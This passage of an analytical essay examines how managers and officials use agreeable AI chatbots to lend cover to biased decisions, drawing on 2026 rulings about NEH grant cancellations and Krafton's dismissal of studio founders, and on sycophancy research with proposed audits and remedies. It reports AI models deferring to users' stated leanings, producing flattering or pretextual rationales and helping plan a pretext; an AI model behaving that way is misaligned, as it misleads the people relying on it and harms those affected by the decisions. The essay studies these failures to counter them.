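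Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, reports that at a hearing on 24 August Orrick thought the employees were unlikely to win a longer-lasting order preserving their jobs. The record had not persuaded him that they would probably succeed, though this does not settle whether Meta's AI selected anyone. He suggested that arbitration was a better place for their claims, including their request for an independent audit of the layoffs.

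Meta's defence would do little to help the manager's employer, because nobody disputes that she made the decision. But the employee in the promotion case has the same problem with evidence as the Meta workers. He wasn't there when she consulted the chatbot, and he may never learn that she did unless the promotion file or a notice, such as the one Illinois requires, mentions it.

### The federal position on disparate impact

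The federal government has largely stopped supporting disparate-impact claims. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts" and told agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, had already withdrawn its guidance on AI in hiring. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the EEOC had cited the guidance when it backed Mobley earlier in the case. In December 2025, the Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact rules for programmes that receive federal money.

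But an executive order can't repeal a statute. As Chang points out, Title VII's text still provides for disparate-impact claims, and private plaintiffs can bring them without the government's help. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that existing employees can also bring disparate-impact claims for age discrimination, although an employer can defend itself by showing it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The dispute in *Mobley* about job applicants would therefore not prevent such a claim by the 58-year-old, who already works for the company.

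He could not show a pattern from one refusal by one manager. If he could show that managers across the company turned down older staff far more often than younger ones, he might challenge the promotion system itself. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), a race discrimination case, the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims against promotion systems that leave the choice to supervisors' discretion. An employer could not answer such a claim just by showing that a chatbot had endorsed each refusal, since a deferential chatbot would reproduce the managers' pattern.

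A single employee is more likely to claim disparate treatment, a type of claim the executive order does not change. He would need evidence of what the manager was thinking before she wrote her note, and her message to the chatbot may be the best record.

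## Two 2026 rulings on decisions made with ChatGPT

In 2026, two American judges reviewed records of this kind, and each ruled against a decision that people had made with ChatGPT's help. One case concerned government grants and the other the purchase of a video game studio; neither was about employment discrimination. In both cases, people knew what they wanted before they opened ChatGPT, and their exchanges with it became evidence against them.

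### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds research, archives, museums and public education. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 of its grant holders received notices cancelling their grants, which were worth over $100 million. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh ran the cancellations. Both were young officials at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created to cut spending. Scholarly societies, the Authors Guild and individual writers sued, and in May 2026 they won. The facts below come from Judge Colleen McMahon's ruling in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026).

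The president had ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff had already rated each recent grant's connection to DEI as high, medium, low or "not applicable". Before he met the agency's leaders, Fox had also searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "immigrants" and "melting pot", and sorted the results under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He later admitted these labels were subjective.

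Fox then went through the grants that staff had marked "not applicable", looking for more to cancel. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to answer factually in under 120 characters, starting with yes or no and then giving an explanation. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications. Fox copied the explanations into his lists of grants to cancel, in a column headed "DEI Rationale".

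Many of ChatGPT's explanations were absurd. It counted the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany as DEI because the project celebrated Dutch colonial culture, and the preservation of old Boston Pops concerts because they were part of a valuable cultural heritage. It also counted a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans as DEI, but not a reading programme involving veterans in West Texas.

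DOGE eventually listed about 1,477 grants to cancel, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years remained. McMahon found that 1,057 grants lost their funding solely because the process had labelled them DEI.

By law, these decisions belonged to the agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the explanations. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project if the "DEI Rationale" itself showed no DEI component, but he conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and DOGE sent the notices under his name. When lawyers later showed him some of the explanations, he agreed that they did not support calling the projects DEI.

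### Why the court did not blame ChatGPT

The government's lawyers argued that if the grants had been sorted by viewpoint, ChatGPT had done it. The scheming department chair in Rubel and colleagues' example used the same defence when she told her colleagues that the committee had decided. McMahon compared the government's argument to a comedian's character who excused her behaviour by saying the devil made her do it.

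She reasoned that DOGE itself had chosen the tool, written the question, set the test that each grant had to pass, and then adopted the answers. She found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had checked whether ChatGPT's explanations made sense, and the government could not name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. Fox had also defended some of the answers under oath. For instance, he agreed that a film about Jewish women forced into slave labour during the Holocaust was DEI because it focused on Jewish culture and women's voices.

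McMahon concluded that when the government adopts an AI's classifications in its official actions, those classifications count as the government's own under the Constitution. She also ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She ordered the government to withdraw the notices, but did not order it to pay out the money.

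Her ruling came from a trial court, so it does not bind other judges. The American Council of Learned Societies' August 2025 appeal concerned an earlier order dismissing some of its claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

### How well the grants case fits

The officials plainly had an initial leaning, since Fox was calling grants crazy before he asked ChatGPT about any of them. But hostility to DEI was announced government policy, and the government admitted that it had cancelled grants on that basis. Fox and Cavanaugh therefore had less to hide than a manager who dislikes older workers. They mostly needed a reason for each grant, including those with no obvious connection to the policy.

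It is much less certain that ChatGPT deferred to the officials. McMahon wrote that it would "hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests what they were looking for, and had supplied reasons to satisfy the user's "perceived demand". She cited the explanations' poor reasoning. This is a judge's surmise rather than a technical finding, and there are simpler explanations. Almost any project about history or culture relates to inclusion in some way, so a question containing the words "at all" tends to get a yes from an AI even if it isn't deferential. The 120-character limit also left little room for reasoning.

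McMahon also noted that ChatGPT had no context beyond the short descriptions, which would have made Fox's wishes harder to infer. ChatGPT also sometimes answered no. Someone could test for deference by giving it the same descriptions with the question slanted the other way, such as whether the project has any purpose apart from DEI, and counting how many classifications changed.

The clearest difference from the promotion case is that nobody advertised the AI's involvement. In that case, the manager wrote "checked with AI" because she thought it would reassure human resources. Fox passed on ChatGPT's sentences without saying where they came from, so any authority they had came from appearing to be an official's own reasons. The manager would do the same if she pasted the paragraphs on adaptability into the file as her own.

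The explanations also failed to persuade McDonald, their first important reader. He saw that some of them were worthless, but he lost the argument because DOGE had taken over his powers. The grant holders could not judge the explanations, because one version of the notice they received mentioned only the agency's priorities, unspecified breaches of the grant terms and the president's agenda. This case therefore gives almost no support to Premise 5, that other people challenge a decision less because it seems to have been checked.

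### The games studio

The second case arose from a contract that Krafton, a South Korean games company, came to regret. In 2021, Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the underwater game *Subnautica*, for $500 million and promised an earnout, an extra payment that depends on how the business performs after the sale. Once the studio's revenue passed $69.8 million, Krafton would owe $3.12 for every further dollar, up to $250 million. The contract left the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in control of its operations, and Krafton could dismiss them only for serious misconduct such as intentional dishonesty.

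According to Vice Chancellor Lori Will's 2026 ruling in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, Krafton's finance team forecast in May 2025 that releasing *Subnautica 2* in August would trigger an earnout of about $192 million. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, was afraid of looking like a "pushover" and began to consider firing the three men. On 2 June, his head of corporate development, Maria Park, warned him that Krafton would probably still owe the money if it dismissed them, and might also be sued.

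Kim turned to ChatGPT, which also told him that the earnout would be difficult to cancel. He passed this on to Park as a complaint about the contract. But he did not give up, and ChatGPT went on to suggest that he form a task force. Krafton called it Project X, and its job was to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. ChatGPT then wrote a strategy for what to do if the negotiations failed. It advised Krafton to:

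- keep repeating that quality and the trust of fans came first;
- lock down the rights to publish the game on Steam, the main online shop for PC games;
- prepare its legal defence;
- combine hard and soft approaches so that moderates in the studio would push for a compromise.

Will found that Krafton followed most of this over the next month. It posted a message to fans on the studio's websites, falsely stating that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the new game. It blocked the studio from publishing on Steam. Its lawyers sent a formal letter of demands, and staff began collecting evidence about one founder's work on films. On 1 July, Krafton dismissed all three men. The only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game too early.

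By the time of the trial, Krafton had dropped that reason and instead argued that the founders had secretly stepped back from their jobs and that all three men had downloaded large amounts of company data. Will rejected both arguments. Krafton had long known about the founders' smaller roles and accepted them. The downloads were wrong, but the men were trying to protect the studio's work during a takeover, and they returned the files. She concluded that Krafton, facing a huge bill, had gone "searching for a pretext". She reinstated Gill, extended the earnout period by the length of his absence, and left the question of money for a later phase of the case.

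### An adviser that said no and then helped

The first ChatGPT answer that Will reports was the one Kim least wanted, which makes him a less than ideal example for the laundering argument, where a chatbot tells a powerful man what he wants to hear. The answer matched the objection from Park, who knew the contract and had no reason to welcome a lawsuit. If Kim had given both objections the weight they deserved, he would have stopped there.

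Kim first asked ChatGPT whether Krafton could avoid the payment, and later asked what Krafton should do if there was no deal. ChatGPT could help with the second question without changing its answer to the first. This fits Botas and colleagues' finding that models defer more when given a task than in conversation.

ChatGPT was candid for at least one answer, but Kim was not persuaded and carried on. A more candid chatbot would therefore not have been enough to protect the studio.

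The strategy did involve something like laundering. Kim's motive was money, and ChatGPT advised him to talk about quality and fans. The dismissal letters likewise warned of damage to the game's reputation. However, ChatGPT did not invent this reason. Some Krafton executives had already said at a meeting in late May that the game was not ready, although Krafton's creative director favoured releasing it that year. Krafton also never told the founders or the fans that an AI had reviewed its decision, so ChatGPT's role was closer to that of a strategist than a second opinion.

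Kim's message to Park, in translation, was that ChatGPT "now" "starts to answer" that cancelling would be difficult. This could mean that its earlier answers had been more encouraging, but nobody can check because Kim deleted the chat.

### When a chat becomes evidence

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including chatbot conversations, if the request is proportionate to the case and the documents are not legally privileged. The employee in the promotion case would have to sue before he could ask his employer for the manager's chatbot conversation about him. If she had used a personal account, he could seek a subpoena against her as part of that lawsuit. A judge would probably refuse a request for everything she had ever typed to the chatbot.

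In both 2026 cases, ChatGPT's output survived because someone had copied it into an ordinary work system. Fox kept his question and the answers in spreadsheets, and Kim sent the strategy to a colleague. In the grants case, though, the government first produced 27 documents as its complete record, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. It produced about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered a proper search.

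A chat can be good evidence of motive because people tend to be frank with a chatbot and the chat records what they wanted before they had to defend it. The manager's message is evidence of what she thought, but the reply only shows what she was told, unless she acted on it. Will dealt with a similar problem when Krafton found the words "start a new company" in one founder's notes and accused him of planning a rival business. Will accepted his testimony that he was recording a friend's suggestion. She gave ChatGPT's strategy more weight because Krafton had carried most of it out. Similarly, McMahon held the government responsible for explanations that Fox had adopted.

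Two legal protections could keep a chatbot conversation out of court. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer to get legal advice. The work-product rule covers material someone prepares because they expect a lawsuit. In February 2026, two federal courts reached opposite results when applying these protections to chatbot conversations.

In *United States v. Heppner*, a finance executive facing fraud charges used Anthropic's Claude to work through his defence and later gave the results to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff in New York held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection applied, because Claude is not a lawyer, its terms of use gave the executive little reason to expect confidentiality, and his lawyers had not told him to use it. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment case, the employer wanted to see how a former employee, who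 had no lawyer, had used ChatGPT to prepare her lawsuit. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan refused, treating her exchanges as work product. He reasoned that ChatGPT is a tool and not a person, so she had not given up the protection by typing her thoughts into it.

The two results are easier to reconcile than they look because Heppner had lawyers but bypassed them, while Warner was acting as her own lawyer. The rulings still conflict on how typing something into a chatbot affects its confidentiality, and higher courts may have to settle that.

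Neither ruling would help the manager much. When she asked about the promotion, she was making a business decision with no lawyer involved and no lawsuit in view, so the employee could probably obtain the exchange. If she went back to the chatbot after he complained to ask how to defend her refusal, the employer could reasonably claim protection under the approach in *Warner*. The conversation before the decision, which is the most revealing, therefore has the weakest claim to secrecy. Kim's case would be harder, because Park had already warned him about a lawsuit when he asked ChatGPT for help.

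### Deleted chats

A right to see a chat is of little use if the chat no longer exists. People and companies must keep relevant records once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, but the penalties for not doing so are limited. The grants case illustrates this, although the missing records there were messages on Signal, an app that can delete messages automatically.

Under the federal rule that McMahon applied, a court can act only if someone failed to take reasonable steps to keep the material and nothing can replace it. It may then order measures to repair any harm to the other side's case. To presume that the lost material was damaging, it must find that the person meant to deprive the other side of it. Neither carelessness nor choosing an app with disappearing messages is enough. McMahon criticised the officials' habits but imposed no penalty. The plaintiffs had not proved that anyone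 intended to hide evidence, and they had already won without the messages.

This rule would be harder on an employee with a weaker case. If the manager cleared her chat history the day after the refusal, before anyone had complained, she may not have broken any duty. If she cleared it after he complained, he would have a better argument, but he would still have to show why she did it. A missing chat matters most when there is little other evidence, which is also when it is hardest to prove what the chat contained. A copy on the employer's systems would solve the problem if she used the employer's chatbot and the employer kept its logs.

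### The decisions that nobody challenged

ChatGPT's involvement did not protect either decision in court, which is evidence against the idea that AI support makes a biased decision safe. But this evidence comes only from decisions that someone challenged. If laundering works, the people affected accept the decision, so nobody asks for the chat and no court reviews it.

Suppose employers make 1,000 biased decisions with an agreeable AI's support, and only 50 reach a judgment. If the courts overturn 40 of those, anyone who read only the rulings would think that AI support fails to protect such decisions 80% of the time, even though 960 of the 1,000 would still stand.

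The two cases were also far from typical. The plaintiffs in the grants case included organisations with thousands of members, and the studio's former owners were fighting over as much as $250 million. An employee who has lost one promotion has much less money to spend on a lawsuit and much less to gain from it. The facts were unusually clear-cut too. A judge can easily see through a claim that a Dutch colonial house involves diversity policy, but would find far less to object to in several sensible paragraphs about adaptability.

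But an unchallenged decision is not necessarily a successful case of laundering. Most of the 950 in the example might have gone unchallenged without any AI, because lawsuits are expensive and people seldom learn the real reasons for a decision. Good consultations are also missing from the record. If Kim had accepted ChatGPT's first answer, Krafton would have left the studio alone, and there would have been no trial to reveal that a chatbot had talked a chief executive out of a bad idea.

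## Ways to make the second opinion independent

Most biased decisions never reach a court, so a remedy has to work while the manager consults the AI or before anyone approves her decision. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have tested what happens when they show an AI a doctor's opinion before it gives its own.

### Withholding the leaning

The simplest way to attack premise 2, that the AI bends toward the leaning, is to hide the leaning from it. Telling the AI to ignore the leaning is a poor substitute. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors a version of GPT-4 set up as a diagnostic partner. One group pasted in only the case notes. The other worked on the case first, then pasted in the notes with their own answers. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the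 doctor's view. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time if it had seen them and 3% of the time if it hadn't.

Hiding the manager's opinion can make the AI's advice worse, because the opinion may be good. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases. After seeing an expert's reasoning, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often. After seeing reasoning that missed the correct diagnosis, they included it 5.4 points less often on average, and GPT-4o did so 29.8 points less often. The gain partly overstates the benefit, since a model could copy the right answer from the expert's list. Still, the manager should tell the AI that the employee turned down two courses,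 and leave out what she concludes from that.

Software can remove some of the manager's leaning from her question. In *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), models turned users' statements into questions before answering. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and it worked best when a separate model did the rewriting. The topics were hobbies, relationships and health, so nobody knows how well it works for promotions. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped much less, although *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a third-person perspective cut sycophancy by up to 63.8% in debates. Lopez and colleagues had some success adding a sentence in which the clinician admits to being unsure. In three models, this recovered most or all of the diagnoses lost to bad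 reasoning and kept the benefit of good reasoning. The manager may not feel unsure, but an employer's system could add the sentence anyway.

The AI also needs a new chat with no memory of her, because past conversations can make a model more agreeable, as the title of *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) indicates. Even then, she can bias the second opinion without stating a view, by describing the employee unfavourably.

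### Letting someone else choose the facts

Turning statements into questions doesn't help when the question already contains the user's view. *ELEPHANT* (2025) gives the example of someone who asks how to approach a "difficult coworker".

Human resources could instead assemble the employee's appraisals, training records and account of his own work, and put the question to the AI. This makes the AI's agreement better evidence, which addresses premise 3. It also limits the damage from premise 1, because the file may contain things that a biased manager forgot. Under *Staub*, a reviewer also needs facts from other people to break the link between a manager's bias and the decision.

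This takes time, and human resources may not know which facts matter for the job. The manager also wrote six years of appraisals, so her bias could already be in the file. Comments from colleagues and the employee would only partly correct this.

When the AI isn't given the manager's view, its own bias also matters more. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) found that models screening résumés tended to favour candidates who were not sceptical of AI, even though the sceptical versions were professional and stressed checking and accountability. The effect was limited compared with that of real differences in qualifications, but an employee who wrote cautiously about new software in his self-assessment could lose out in the same way. *BiasLab* recommends that organisations test a model's leanings on relevant topics before adopting it and keep the results for auditors.

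### Recording the human view before the AI answers

If the manager writes down her view and reasons before consulting the AI, on a dated form it can't read, human resources can see which reasons were hers, which came from the AI, and whether the AI ever changes managers' minds. This mainly addresses premise 5, because "checked with AI" means little if no check has changed a decision in two years.

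Writing down a view before seeing the AI's advice can commit the decision-maker to that view. De Brito Duarte and Campos, in *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, warn that delaying the AI's advice until people have formed an opinion can trigger confirmation bias. Kamada, Takahashi and colleagues, in *Exploring the Effects of User Trust in Generative AI on Decision-Making*, had 12 people judge ten loan applications alone and then with ChatGPT. Their accuracy was 54.2% alone and 53.3% with ChatGPT. The study is tiny, and ChatGPT had little to offer them because it was right only 49.2% of the time. The few participants who did better with ChatGPT than either they or ChatGPT did alone often used it early, to understand the problem.

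Everett and colleagues' trial is more encouraging. Doctors who consulted the AI after forming their own view scored 82%, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources. Those who consulted it first scored 85%. They did not do significantly better overall than the doctors who consulted it second, but they scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Among the doctors who consulted it second, scores on those items rose in 52 cases after the consultation and fell in 12. Committing to a view first evidently did not stop doctors from changing it, though none of them was deciding about a possible rival.

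An employer could get most of both benefits by having the manager and the AI answer separately, then comparing their answers. The manager can defeat this by consulting a chatbot on her phone before she records her own answer.

### Asking for the strongest opposing case

A manager who has to read the best case for promoting the employee is less likely to treat a one-sided answer as corroboration (premise 4). The best evidence comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides of little-known questions in science and technology, such as whether American policy in the 1970s constrained an existing market for supersonic aircraft. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time,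 accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

These questions had correct answers, and few participants could have had much at stake in them. An employer also can't assume that another AI would judge the debate as well as a person. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

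Groups have long appointed a devil's advocate to challenge the majority. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) reports that people in this role often argue weakly for views they don't hold, and that an AI devil's advocate improved some groups' risk predictions under certain conditions. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), junior group members felt less isolated when an AI also disagreed with the majority, but they described its effect on decisions as subtle, and some doubted it was worth the mental effort.

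Two studies may provide better evidence about managers. Liu, Manson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Recommender*, propose comparing an AI that challenges managers with one that makes recommendations. A registered trial, *Chatbots as Idea Evaluation Sparring Partners*, will compare supportive, critical, balanced and ordinary chatbots, with and without a recorded first assessment. Neither study has published results.

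Opposing arguments can also change the minds of people who were right. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), people judged two versions of a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save several, then read an AI's counterargument. About 32% reversed their judgment in one version and 37% in the other. Neither version has an agreed answer, so the reversals can't count as corrections.

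If a manager asks an AI to argue against her decision about an employee, it will object whatever the facts, so the fact that it objects is no evidence that she is wrong. Only the content of the objection can help her, for instance by reminding her that the employee trained half the team. If she wants to protect herself from blame, she can use the AI's arguments to prepare her replies to human resources and then write that she "considered the counterarguments".

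### Telling decision-makers they must justify themselves

People who expect to defend a decision might check the AI's advice more carefully, which would weaken premise 4. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Check the box!* with 93 people, mostly psychology students, who played personnel professionals. In each of two tasks, they chose five of ten applicants using an AI dashboard that overrated two applicants and underrated one. One group received basic instructions, and another also received a warning that such systems make errors. A third learned that data protection law made them responsible for checking the system, and that they would have to explain their choices afterwards.

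| Group | Correct choices out of 5, first task | Correct choices out of 5, second task | Own rating of their decisions, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 4.10 | 4.46 | 3.72 |
| Warned about errors | 4.39 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Told to justify their choices | 4.16 | 4.19 | 4.16 |

Having to justify their choices had no significant effect on how much people checked or how well they chose. The warning did increase checking. In the first task, the warned group opened about 15 pages of detailed information on applicants, compared with 8 in the basic group. But they did not choose significantly better, and they rated their own decisions significantly higher. The warning therefore left people more satisfied with decisions that were no better, which is an awkward result for anyone who wants to fix overconfidence by training managers. (In preliminary results from Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues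 (2025), in *Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions*, guidance on writing prompts did not significantly reduce confirmation bias either.)

The basic group already chose more than four of the five correctly, so there was little room for improvement. Kupfer and colleagues also point out that people in any experiment expect to be evaluated. They cite earlier research in which people performed better when they had to answer for how they decided, but not when they had to answer for the result. That research suggests human resources should ask the manager where she looked for evidence in the employee's favour, not just why she refused him.

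Two other studies examine how accountability affects people's use of AI advice. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe repeating their Dutch school experiment with some participants who know beforehand that they will be accountable, but the abstract gives no result. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026), a registered trial that varies people's accountability for an AI's errors, runs until December 2027. Even when managers have to justify their decisions, they can ask a chatbot to write the justification.

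### Training models to resist pressure

Developers can also attack premise 2 by making the model less deferential, but it is hard to remove only the agreement that the evidence doesn't support. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) tried steering on Llama-3-8B, a small and fairly old model. Buchan measured how the model's internal activity differed between agreeing and disagreeing, then pushed that activity toward disagreement. On topics where the model had agreed with both of two opposite opinions, agreement fell by 89%. But agreement with plain facts, such as that the Earth is round, also fell by 14%. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) warns that reducing sycophancy can make a model less responsive to new information in general.

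Lopez and colleagues measured a similar trade-off by arguing with the models about their diagnoses. As they gave GPT-5 more time to reason, the share of correct diagnoses it kept after a plausible wrong argument rose from 54.3% to 93.8%, but the share of wrong diagnoses it corrected after a sound argument fell from 86.4% to 26.3%. GPT-4o changed its diagnosis after nearly every argument, good or bad. A promotion adviser that resisted arguments as GPT-5 did with more reasoning time might ignore the manager's true report that the employee turned down two courses.

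A resistant AI can also do harm by being persuasive. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by over 20 percentage points, but one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when participants knew that it came from a bank with an interest in the outcome. *AI Consilium* (2026) raises the same concern about medical second opinions, which can be plausible and still mislead a doctor.

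Reliance can also grow with time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists using an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. They initially rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but only 12% by the second year. Patient mortality didn't change, so their growing trust may have been justified. But if managers came to trust an AI promotion adviser similarly, they would become less likely to reject its recommendations even if it were biased against older employees. An employer that advertises its AI as independent gives managers another reason to stop checking its recommendations.

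### A paired-prompt audit

An employer can measure deference before relying on any of these remedies. Suppose it submits each of 200 past promotion files twice, in separate new chats, changing only a sentence that says the manager is inclined to promote the employee or inclined not to. If the AI recommends promotion in 70% of cases after the favourable sentence and 40% after the unfavourable one, the stated leaning has moved the rate by 30 percentage points. The sentence must not include reasons because, as *BASIL* notes, adding valid evidence to a prompt may justify a different answer.

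This result also gives an estimate of d, the probability of automatic agreement in the earlier arithmetic. If p is the rate at which the AI would recommend promotion on its own assessment, then:

rate after a favourable leaning = d + (1 − d)p

rate after an unfavourable leaning = (1 − d)p

Subtracting one from the other gives d, which is 0.3 here, and p is then about 57%. If the AI's own assessments are right 80% of the time, its agreement should raise a manager's 60% belief to about 75%, not 86%. The employer can test the estimate by submitting the files a third time with no leaning, which should produce about 114 recommendations. A much lower number would mean that favourable leanings sway the AI more than unfavourable ones. One neutral wording may not be enough. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) uses five and takes the majority answer as the model's independent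 view.

The employer could not learn any of this by counting how often managers and the AI agree. Two competent judges who work separately and are each right 95% of the time will agree on about 90% of yes-or-no decisions. A manager who is right 60% of the time will also get about 90% agreement from an AI that agrees automatically in 78% of cases and is otherwise right 80% of the time. In a real example from Buchan, Llama-3 consistently preferred books to films. It agreed 90% of the time with users who said books are better, which could be mistaken for flattery, but it usually disagreed with users who said the opposite.

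To repeat the audit by protected group, the employer splits the results. Suppose half the files belong to employees aged 50 and over:

| Employees | Recommended after a favourable leaning | After an unfavourable leaning | Effect of the leaning | With no leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 aged 50 and over | 74 | 34 | 40 points | 57 |
| 100 under 50 | 66 | 46 | 20 points | 57 |

The AI treats both groups alike when the manager states no leaning, but a manager's doubts lower the results for older employees by 23 points and for younger ones by only 11. With 100 files in each group, that 12-point difference could easily be chance, as could any difference below about 14 points. The older employees' files might also differ in other ways, so the employer should resubmit each file with only the age and dates changed. It can test for sex or ethnicity in the same way by changing names and pronouns.

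An AI that gives the same answer for every file would show no deference and pass this audit, but it would be useless. In *You Are Rejected!* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat rated every candidate in a hiring exercise "Strongly Recommend". The audit should therefore include some files where the right answer is clear. A general sycophancy score can't replace the audit. Naveed and Fain found that how readily a chatbot changed factual answers under pressure did not necessarily predict how generously it judged users' own work. The audit also misses a leaning that the manager conveys through her choice of facts. To detect it, the employer could compare the AI's answers to managers' real messages with its answers to files that human resources has prepared for the same employees.

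### When the manager keeps asking

A manager who dislikes an answer can argue with the AI or start again. Hong and colleagues measured how many turns 17 models took to give in to a user. Larger models and those trained to reason held out better, but sycophancy remained common.

Even an AI that never defers will eventually endorse a decision-maker's mistaken leaning if she keeps starting again and asking the same question. The system can counter this by putting the question to the AI several times itself and reporting the majority answer. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of five independent answers reduces the chance of endorsing a mistaken leaning from 20% to about 6%.

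However, voting doesn't help against deference. An AI that agrees automatically half the time endorses a mistaken leaning in 60% of single answers and 68% of five-answer votes. Lopez and colleagues saw voting both help and fail when they ran each case 20 times. On average, the models repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal recommendations that a mistaken clinician had introduced. Keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half the runs cut the average to 5.3%, but GPT-4o's rate was still 29.6%. The employer should therefore hide the manager's leaning from the AI before taking a vote.

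### Keeping the full prompt with the decision

The last remedy, which directly addresses premise 5, is to keep everything the manager typed in the promotion file, along with every answer and abandoned attempt. Human resources can then see that she mentioned a keen younger colleague and never asked about the employee's strengths. Support for this remedy comes more from court cases than from experiments, since surviving prompts became evidence in both 2026 rulings. It works only if someone reads the record, and it exposes employees' personal details to more people. It may also lead managers to write prompts with reviewers in mind, or to use AI on their own phones instead.

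A manager who only wants cover for her decision can get around any remedy that depends on her cooperation. She can hide her leaning but choose damaging facts, settle her reasons with a private chatbot before recording them, or switch to a more deferential model. Only remedies she doesn't control would still work. Human resources would choose the facts and put the question, without her view, to a model that has passed the audit, and the system would keep a record of every attempt. The employer would also have to disregard any note saying "checked with AI" that came without the full record. She could still use a private chatbot to improve her wording, but she could no longer present its agreement as a check.

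None of this restrains an employer that wants cover. It could choose an agreeable model, skip the audit, or have its lawyers run the audit and then claim the results are privileged. Someone outside the company, such as a regulator, would have to demand the audit and read it.
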